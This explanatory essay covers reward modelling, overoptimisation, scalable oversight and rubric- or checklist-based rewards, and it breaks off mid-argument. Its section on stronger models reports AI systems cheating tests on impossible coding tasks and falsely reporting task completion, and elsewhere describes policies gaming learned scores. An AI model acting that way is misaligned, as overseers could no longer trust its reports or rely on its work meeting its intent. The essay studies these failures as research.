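# Overseeing superhuman AI models with rewards built from human-chosen criteria: the argument and its gaps

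## Training from human judgement and its limits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is widely used to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into one that answers requests usefully. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. The method assumes that a person who reads two answers can tell which is better. That assumption is safe enough for a summary of a news story, but much less safe for the long mathematical proofs and large pieces of software that AI models now produce.

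To address faults in the ordinary method, some researchers propose replacing its single learned score with separate, readable criteria that people choose, such as "is it factual?" and "is it detailed enough?", and combining the scores on each. They argue that people could then supervise models more able than themselves by inspecting simple criteria instead of whole outputs. The proposal's success depends on whether this removes the bottleneck of human judgement or only moves it to choosing, scoring and weighting the criteria.

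### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given a prompt, it writes two answers, y1 and y2, and a person picks the better one. This is a holistic judgement: a verdict on each answer as a whole, with no list of reasons attached. From many thousands of such comparisons the researchers train a preference model (many papers say "reward model"), which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, R(y), for an answer y. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

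p(y1 preferred) = σ(R(y1) − R(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose R(y1) = 2 and R(y2) = 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the preference model predicts that people will choose y1 about 73 times in 100. Training penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picked y1 and 1.31 if they picked y2, and training adjusts the scores to make the actual choice more probable. Only differences count, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

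R is trained only on which answers people chose. The comparisons don't record why, so two preference models could fit the same choices while rewarding quite different things.

Once the score exists, researchers can train the policy against it. The policy writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over and over. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy alone: it draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had an assistant write 20 chains of reasoning for each question in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept the chain that their preference model scored highest. Accuracy came out at 65.6%, against 61.9% when the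 assistant answered directly. (Some of that gain may come from the reasoning and not from the selection.)

### Pushing the score too far

A preference model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while failing to achieve, or while damaging, what the reward's designers meant it to represent. Overoptimisation is reward hacking of a learned score. Past some point, further optimisation makes the outputs worse by the standard that the score approximates.

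The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they replaced human judges with a preference model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model defined the true quality of an answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

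They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the optimised policy's answers have drifted from the original policy's. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly losses reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so a researcher who continues to twice the best distance because the proxy score is rising gains nothing. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of the same general shape, d(α − β log d). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results for n up to 60,000.

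Larger proxies and more comparison data reduced the decline. Penalizing drift from the original policy is a common remedy, but in this setup it did not improve the trade-off and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the "truth" was itself a model. The experiment shows that an imperfect score can fail when a model is heavily optimised against it, even if the labels behind the score are perfectly consistent. It doesn't cover any gap between the labels and what people actually want, or deliberate manipulation, which the paper concedes its models were not capable of. Researchers are still studying the pattern. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a new law to experiments with a 70-billion-parameter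 gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also describe performance that can plateau or degrade beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

Stronger models still engage in reward hacking in the wider sense. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues grant that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry that errors on harder tasks may not be.

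### Supervising work beyond the supervisors

Overoptimisation would be only a nuisance if people could always notice the decline by looking at the outputs. When they cannot, the problem is called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues had earlier defined it, in 2016, as the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that the volume of AI output risks overwhelming reviewers long before models write things that no expert can understand.

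Here, "superhuman" means better at a particular task than the people who must judge the work. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it is easy to oversee because people can readily check its answers.

Researchers can't tell whether a method of oversight succeeded if nobody can judge the model's work. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the further practical question of what an overseer should do when a model trained under such a method appears to be misbehaving, since the overseer might be mistaken.

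Bowman and colleagues avoid the problem with sandwiching, an idea from Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the model is stronger than ordinary participants but weaker than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result at the end. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a stronger model, except that experts can check the result.

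Their first experiment was a relaxed version that used existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to get through. They worked first with a chat assistant and then without one.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
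| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates, untimed for QuALITY) | 90% | 93.5% |

People and an unreliable model together did better than either alone, which is encouraging, but the people also became slightly overconfident on average. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% without the assistant, slightly below their accuracy, to 80% with it, slightly above their accuracy. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they had little means of checking them.

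The setup also favoured the participants. They saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, and the researchers excluded two of the ten participants for doing too well unaided. Bowman and colleagues do not claim that chatting with a model is an adequate way to oversee more capable ones. The participants' notes do bear on judging by criteria, because some found it useful to put each answer option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, which kept it from inventing context to support a wrong choice.

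Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, such as debate and amplification, but Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 illustrates the problem. An unreleased model had largely produced the manuscripts, which are grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain errors.

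The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. The error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction on which the other two depended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his specialism, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician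 describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

Some of the reviewers' difficulty came from poor exposition and the number of papers rather than from superhuman depth. Mathematics is also a favourable case for oversight, because a proof is either valid or not, and a machine could check which for much of the release. The rest depended on expert readers, and OpenAI had said in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without them. Even a complete Lean check covers only the logic. Techno-Science points out that whether a result is new or worth having is a separate question, which the few people who know the field still have to judge.

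Most of what people want from AI models can't be checked by a tool like Lean. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for anyone to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues include much of scientific research among these. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must carry light. A preference model trained on physicists' judgements in 1880 would have rewarded papers that assumed the aether, a mistake that experiments eventually corrected.

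### Two complaints about a single score

There are two different things wrong with a single learned score, and they call for different remedies.

The first problem with a preference model is that people cannot see what it rewards. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons used to train the model, it may learn to reward length itself, even in answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Someone looking at a score of 3.2 cannot tell how much of it is for length. Compositional preference models are attractive because they build the score out of named features, which makes it more readable and would partly solve this problem.

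The second complaint is that the score is built from judgements that people cannot make well. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose options that only appear to match their intent, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. Even if the preference model were fully legible and copied the labellers' verdicts perfectly, the hand would still not be holding the ball. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the model reproduce the labellers' mistake more closely.

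Bowkis and colleagues argue that when researchers optimise outputs for human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, so on hard tasks approval is no longer good evidence of correctness. Naming the parts of a score helps with this only if people can judge the parts better than the whole.

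## How a reward is built from named criteria

In a decomposed reward, a scorer rates how well an output meets each criterion on a list. The scorer could be a person but is nearly always a language model. An aggregation rule, usually a weighted sum, then combines the scores into the single number that training requires.

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of such a reward, the compositional preference model, and suggests that it could help people oversee models with superhuman capabilities. Later researchers kept the basic method but changed where the criteria and weights come from, and began to train models directly against the resulting reward.

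### Thirteen criteria and fourteen weights

Go and colleagues wrote the thirteen criteria themselves: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, enough detail, bias, failure to consider individual preferences, repetition, failure to consider context, and excessive length. They wanted a list diverse enough to cover whatever makes people prefer an answer, without too much overlap between entries. They used the same thirteen for two rather different collections of human comparisons, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (replies to Reddit posts). They also added the answer's length, which a program can count, as a fourteenth quantity.

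A language model then scores each answer on thirteen criteria, using a separate prompt for each. The factuality prompt contains the conversation and an instruction to give only a number from 1 ("egregiously incorrect") to 10 ("fully correct"). A higher score should be better on every criterion, including those for faults. For bias, 1 means very biased and 10 means not biased at all. Go and colleagues tried two scorers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They rescaled the scores on each criterion to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training data, so a rescaled score of 1.2 is 1.2 standard deviations above average.

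It remains to decide how much each criterion counts, and here the human comparisons come back. Write r(y) for the fourteen scores of an answer y, and λ for a list of fourteen weights. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers, finds the weights that best predict which of two answers people chose:

p(y1 preferred) = σ(λ · (r(y1) − r(y2)))

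The dot means multiplying each weight by the difference between the two answers on that criterion, then adding up the results. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with R(y) = λ · r(y). A compositional model therefore makes the same kind of prediction as an ordinary preference model, from the same kind of data. But training can adjust only fourteen weights, compared with about 3 billion parameters in a conventional preference model based on Flan-T5-XL. The compositional model can't learn to reward anything missing from the list of criteria, except through quirks of the scorer.

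In this design, researchers choose the criteria, and human raters' comparisons of whole answers determine the weights. Go and colleagues kept those comparisons but replaced the opaque function that turns them into a score.

### A worked example

One of the paper's examples is the question "What things can I create with java programming?" One answer describes Java as a language for creating applications that run on a computer. The other answer is "Robots". With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the three criteria with the largest weights on HH-RLHF work out like this:

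| Criterion | Weight | "Applications" answer | "Robots" | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |

The weighted scores add up to about 0.83 for the first answer and 0.00 for the second. Since σ(0.83) is about 0.70, the model predicts that people will choose the first answer about 70 times in 100. These sums leave out the other eleven weights. The paper prints scores for two of the eleven. The answers tie on readability, but the first answer scores better on considering context, which adds 0.10 and would raise the prediction to about 72 times in 100.

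The table shows why the first answer won. Factuality accounts for about half of the gap, even though it has the smallest of the three weights, because the answers differ most on it. The low factuality score for "Robots" is a little odd, since the answer is poor but not false. Programmers do write software for robots in Java. It looks as if a general impression that the answer was bad affected its score on a criterion that was supposed to be separate. Go and colleagues found that scores on their criteria mostly rise and fall together, and they attribute this to some criteria addressing similar things.

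In another example, about the history of the Mona Lisa, one answer correctly attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, while the other names the wrong painter and the wrong century. GPT-3.5 gave the false answer a factuality score of 0.278, slightly above average, and gave both answers the same high score for detail. On the five criteria with printed scores, the model's preference for the true answer comes to about 0.68, a bit weaker than its preference against "Robots". A person who knows the painting could spot the mistake in the factuality score at once, but the score would look plausible to someone who doesn't.

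The weights are also readable, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can tell how much a preference model rewards length. The weight on length is 0.101, so each standard deviation of extra length adds about a tenth of a point. The model also gives a small positive weight, 0.016, to not being too long.

The weights do not directly measure what people value, though, because they also depend on which model does the scoring. When Flan-T5 did the scoring instead, the human choices and the criteria stayed the same, but the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037, and the weight on readability fell from 0.184 to −0.120. The negative weight surely does not mean that the raters disliked readable answers. When criteria overlap, logistic regression can move weight from one to another with little effect on the predictions, and the two scorers also interpret the criteria differently. Go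 and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between scorers, except for a few criteria, which is fair for detail and factuality, since they came second and third with both.

### Testing the compositional model

For a fair comparison, Go and colleagues trained a conventional preference model from Flan-T5-XL, which was also one of their scorers. They drew 20,000 comparisons from each dataset. The policy was Flan-T5-Large, a smaller model with 780 million parameters. They used best-of-n sampling rather than training the policy against any of the rewards, with up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. When GPT-3.5 was the scorer, they stopped at 16 answers to limit computation.

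One experiment split the data into two halves of 10,000 comparisons and fitted a separate model to each. The first model picked the best of n answers, and the second scored the picks. If the first model has fitted chance patterns in its own sample, its scores should diverge from the second model's as n grows. The scores diverged for the conventional models but stayed much closer for the compositional models, even at n = 256. The compositional models needed only about 500 comparisons to become consistent.

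This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two models share a scorer and a list of criteria and differ only in fourteen weights, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. If the list omits something that matters, both models will omit it. A further check partly addressed this concern. The team used two conventional preference models, which other researchers had trained on larger and more varied data, to pick the answers. The compositional models' scores stayed closer to these outside models' scores than the small conventional model's did.

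The overoptimisation test borrowed its design from Gao and colleagues, with the two outside models as the "gold" standard and a proxy trained by each method. The gap between proxy and gold widened with n for every method, but it was smaller for the compositional models and the gold score began to diverge later. Go and colleagues also calculated how closely the rankings of average gold and proxy scores matched across different values of n, where 1 means that the two always rise together:

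| Proxy | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 scorer | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 scorer | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Conventional | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On SHP, the conventional proxy's rising score was almost useless for predicting the gold score. The GPT-3.5 figures cover only the easy range up to n = 16, so the Flan-T5 row is the better comparison, and the compositional model still leads there by a wide margin. But even 256 samples apply little optimisation pressure compared with the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues reached.

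These results don't show whether the chosen answers were good, so the team compared the highest-scoring of 16 answers under each reward with a random pick from the same 16. Claude 2, an Anthropic language model that had played no part in the scoring, judged which was better. A win rate of 0.5 would mean that choosing by the reward was no better than choosing at random.

| Reward used to pick the answer | HH-RLHF | SHP |
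|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 scorer | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 scorer | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Conventional, same data | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Conventional, larger outside data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

The clearest result is the gap between 0.742 and 0.588 on HH-RLHF, where both methods used the same underlying model and the same comparisons. On SHP the gap is only 0.016, with standard errors of about 0.04, so the two methods are indistinguishable there. The team ran the GPT-3.5 version only once, so its figures have no error estimate. The opaque preference model in the last row, which had more data, did as well as the best compositional model on HH-RLHF. This suggests that part of the advantage of named criteria depends on comparisons being scarce.

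An experiment in an appendix suggests that splitting up the judgement accounts for only a small part of the gain. Go and colleagues ranked answers using the helpfulness score alone, which is close to a holistic judgement, and got a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF. Six criteria gave 0.754 and all fourteen quantities gave 0.742, with standard errors of about 0.03. So roughly three quarters of the improvement over the conventional model came from asking a general-purpose language model one broad question, and the other criteria added about as much as the margin of error. Go and colleagues suggest that the conventional model had too little data, whereas the language model could draw on its much larger general training.

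The choice of scorer made more difference than the number of criteria. Win rates and agreement with the outside preference models rose steadily as the team enlarged the Flan-T5 scorer from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The team concludes that the method should improve as language models do. The exact wording of the criteria seems to matter less. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased all thirteen descriptions, the win rate was 0.717, not significantly different from the original 0.742.

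The named scores also let the team track how selection changed the answers. As n grew, the chosen answers improved more on detail and on considering context than on readability.

The paper's experiments are much more modest than its aims. The policies were small models by the standards of the time, and they answered ordinary questions whose answers any competent adult could have judged. Claude 2 judged them in place of human raters, a limitation that Go and colleagues acknowledge. The scorers were also larger models than the policies, a relation that would be reversed with a superhuman policy.

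### Rubrics for each prompt

A fixed list of thirteen criteria has to apply equally to a question about Java and a question about chest pain. In 2025 several groups turned to rubrics written for each prompt. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, which can be as specific as the prompt allows. For example, a rubric item might require the answer to name a particular drug and dose, rather than just to be factually correct.

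Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. They hoped to extend the success of training on checkable problems, such as mathematics and coding, to medicine and science. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wj cj(x, y) / Σ wj

Here cj is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wj is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length. If the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula reduces to the ordinary checkable reward for a mathematics problem.

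One of their rubrics belongs to a question about a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic: how much sodium bicarbonate should the patient receive in the first four hours? The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is risky. The rubric has seven items:

| Item | Label | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
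| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

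The weights add up to 5.3. One answer might apply the formula, use the patient's data accurately and interpret the base deficit, but then recommend all 780 without a warning. It meets items worth 2.0, so its reward is 2.0/5.3, or about 0.38. Another answer might recommend 150, explain that the correction is partial and warn about going too fast, but show no working. Its reward is 2.6/5.3, or about 0.49. The safe answer gets the higher reward, but the dangerous one still gets more than three quarters as much.

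Gunjal and colleagues chose these four weights by hand, one for each label, rather than fitting them to human comparisons as in the compositional model. In most of their experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write the criteria and assign the labels. Nobody had to compare two whole answers, which removes one of the two places where human judgement entered the earlier design, but the approach relies on somebody already having a good answer.

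They also tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the scorer sees the answer with the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The criteria guide the scorer, but no formula combines them, so nobody can tell from the rating how much each one contributed.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely. The baseline used the same procedure, except that GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation gave relative improvements over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult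 multiple-choice science questions.

The larger number comes from a test that uses rubrics, so the policy was in effect trained for the test's format. The 7% is better evidence that the training taught something more general. Both numbers come from the implicit variant, which did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use rubrics for oversight, because the most successful variant gives up the separate scores that a person could inspect.

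A smaller experiment helps to show where the gains come from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the scorer had to work with | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric that drew on a reference answer added 12. So part of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, but turning that knowledge into explicit criteria added about 4 points. Rubrics written by physicians gave a similar result, 34.8%.

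Specific criteria seem to matter more than careful weights. Gunjal and colleagues tried using the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. This fixed list did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, which they attribute to its failure to capture the requirements and common mistakes of particular prompts. The four criteria look a lot like entries on Go and colleagues' list. Removing the importance labels from the prompt-specific rubrics did no harm, with a score of 38.8% without labels and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the "essential" items lowered the score to 34.9%.

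The finding most relevant to oversight is that rubrics can help weak scorers. The team built about 3,000 pairs, each with a physician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy, and measured how often language models of various sizes gave the better answer a higher score. Rubrics helped at every size, and the smallest models gained the most. In training, a 7-billion-parameter scorer, no larger than the policy, produced a policy that scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The first figure is close to the 27.9% that GPT-4o-mini achieved with rubrics. A 14-billion-parameter scorer gained only 0.1 points, so the benefit in training does not change smoothly with scorer size. A good list of criteria can apparently make up for some lack of ability in the scorer, although here the list came from a stronger model.

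### Checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to everyday instructions. Each checklist item is a yes-or-no question about the answer, which should count as acceptable only if it gets a yes on every item. The checklist for translating "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish has two items, each with the maximum weight of 100: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate and complete translation.

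Several smaller models first attempted each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then wrote a checklist of the ways the attempts could fail and weighted each item from 0 to 100. In experiments, this method gave better training results than extracting a checklist from the instruction alone. It was used to produce checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations.

The same 72-billion-parameter model produces 25 scores between 0 and 100 for each item, and the researchers average them to reduce noise. Language models are bad at some very simple checks, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, so where possible the researchers also check the item with a short program and average in the program's result (0 or 100). The reward is the weighted average across items.

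Despite its name, "reinforcement learning from checklist feedback" uses direct preference optimisation. The policy writes two answers per prompt, the checklist reward determines the winner, and the researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. Training then adjusts the policy to make the winning answers more likely relative to the losing ones. The policy doesn't keep producing new answers for the reward to score, so it has fewer opportunities to exploit flaws in the checklist than it would under the reinforcement learning that Gunjal and colleagues used.

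In the experiments, the same large model scores answers with no criteria, with four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), and with a checklist for each prompt. Go and colleagues' paper lacks this comparison. The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and higher numbers are better on all four tests.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
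|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Large model, no criteria | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large model, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Large model, checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a leading preference model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model obeys detailed constraints, and the other two compare its answers to general requests with those of another model. On a fifth test, FollowBench, checklists raised the rate of satisfying every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while Skywork lowered it to 69.5%.

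The large model's verdicts made the policy worse on all four tests in the table when it judged without criteria, but improved it on all four when it used checklists. This is much better evidence for decomposition itself than the small gap between one criterion and fourteen in the 2023 experiments. The translation example suggests why checklists help. The large model gave 100 points both to a perfect Spanish sentence and to a garbled string of several languages when it had no checklist, and 95.2 and 0 when it had one.

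The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists were the only method to improve scores on every benchmark, but Skywork, a preference model, did slightly better on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval. Preference models were also better at predicting which of two answers people had labelled as superior. On the safety portion of a standard test of such predictions, the checklist reward was right 71.4% of the time and Skywork 93.0%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. A reward can evidently be worse at predicting people's labels and still be better for training on some tasks.

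Early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly. They list as a limitation that a large model supervised a much smaller one throughout. Scoring the answers took about four days on eight high-end processors.

### Rubric rewards in 2026

The weighted sum is still the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The paper's version allows negative weights for behaviour that a policy should avoid. It divides the total by the sum of the positive weights only, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The researchers retested the method on newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Rubric training raised the average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6 for the smaller model and from 44.0 to 50.4 for the larger.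 Teaching the models to imitate good answers from a rubric dataset raised the averages almost as much, to 45.0 and 49.9. Rubric training also made medical answers worse by physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

Researchers now also use rubrics for tasks where a program can check the final result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which checking only the final answer would miss. It reports that combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards has outperformed using either alone.

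*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gave the scorer supporting material that the policy never saw. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics held back from training and improved on four reasoning tests not drawn from those documents. Such material gives the scorer an advantage even if it isn't the more able model, but only for questions that someone has already written about.

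## The argument for overseeing superhuman models this way

Go and colleagues expected people to find it harder and harder to give feedback on future models' answers without help, and they suggested having another language model break the answers into pieces that a person or a model could evaluate. Their method replaces a hard question, such as whether a text is preferable, with questions they called "easier to inspect for a human overseer". They concluded that the method has "the potential" to help oversee "models with superhuman capabilities".

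This claim is modest, and the developers' experiments on everyday questions do not test it. They also acknowledge that the method may not carry over to unfamiliar cases, including agents that perform at a superhuman level, because people select the criteria and word the scoring prompts. This limitation is serious because the argument is about overseeing those agents.

A recent survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), similarly distinguishes evaluators that apply human criteria to many outputs from rewards that come from elsewhere, such as the observable consequences of an action. On this classification, a human-written rubric saves people from judging every answer, but it is still human judgement in a reusable form.

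### Five premises

Go and colleagues do not set out a step-by-step argument for superhuman oversight. The following is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for one to succeed:

1. People cannot reliably judge the model's output as a whole.
2. They can name criteria that cover what matters about it.
3. A person or a model can score each criterion reliably, even on superhuman work.
4. The scores combine into a sound overall verdict.
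5. All of this survives training against the reward.

If the premises hold, people can supervise a model whose work they could not assess directly.

Premise 1 gives the reason for wanting such a method. If it were false, people could judge the outputs themselves. The case that the method would work depends on all of the other four. Premises 1 and 2 can both be true, although the less people understand about a piece of work, the less likely they are to know what a good one requires. A town council that cannot assess the design of a bridge, for example, can still ask for one that carries a certain load, survives a flood and stays within budget. It then needs an engineer to tell it whether the design meets those demands, and premise 3 covers that step.

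Suppose a model writes a treatment plan for a patient with several interacting diseases. The plan combines nine drugs on a changing schedule and draws on patterns in the medical literature that no clinician has noticed. No clinician can say whether the plan as a whole is better than standard care, so a group of doctors chooses five criteria, and a language model scores the plan and standard care on each from 0 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

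| Criterion | New plan | Standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doses stay within safe limits | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The drugs do not interact dangerously | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| The plan fits the patient's records | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The cited studies support its claims | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Expected benefit to the patient | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Reward, with equal weights** | **0.92** | **0.86** |

The approach is attractive because the doctors can see why the plan won, even though they never had to assess it as a whole. A pharmacist can check the doses, and anyone with library access and enough time can look up the cited studies.

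However, the new plan wins only because of its expected benefit. On the other four criteria alone, the standard plan would score higher, 0.95 to 0.925. Expected benefit is also the criterion doctors are least able to check, since judging it is almost the same as judging whether the plan is any good. This would probably happen often, because a superhuman plan is worth having when it does something clinicians would not have thought of, and that is unlikely to raise its score much on the criteria they can check most easily.

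The example also shows how each premise might fail. The plan might leave the patient too exhausted to live normally, a problem nobody thought to list. The scorer might be wrong about the benefit. Two small shortcomings that each lower the plan's score by a tenth of a point might be fatal in combination. And a policy that trains on thousands of such scores might learn to write plans that the scorer wrongly judges to be well supported.

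A defender could argue for the weaker conclusion that the criteria yield a better verdict than people would reach by looking at the whole, even if that verdict isn't sound. This is much more plausible, and there is good evidence for something like it.

### Simple formulas against expert judgement

That evidence comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared experts with fixed formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The experts weighed the facts of a case to reach an overall judgement, while the formulas combined the same facts in a fixed way. Meehl found that the formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better.

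His earliest example looks like a modern rubric. As Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. He listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, then scored each one 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

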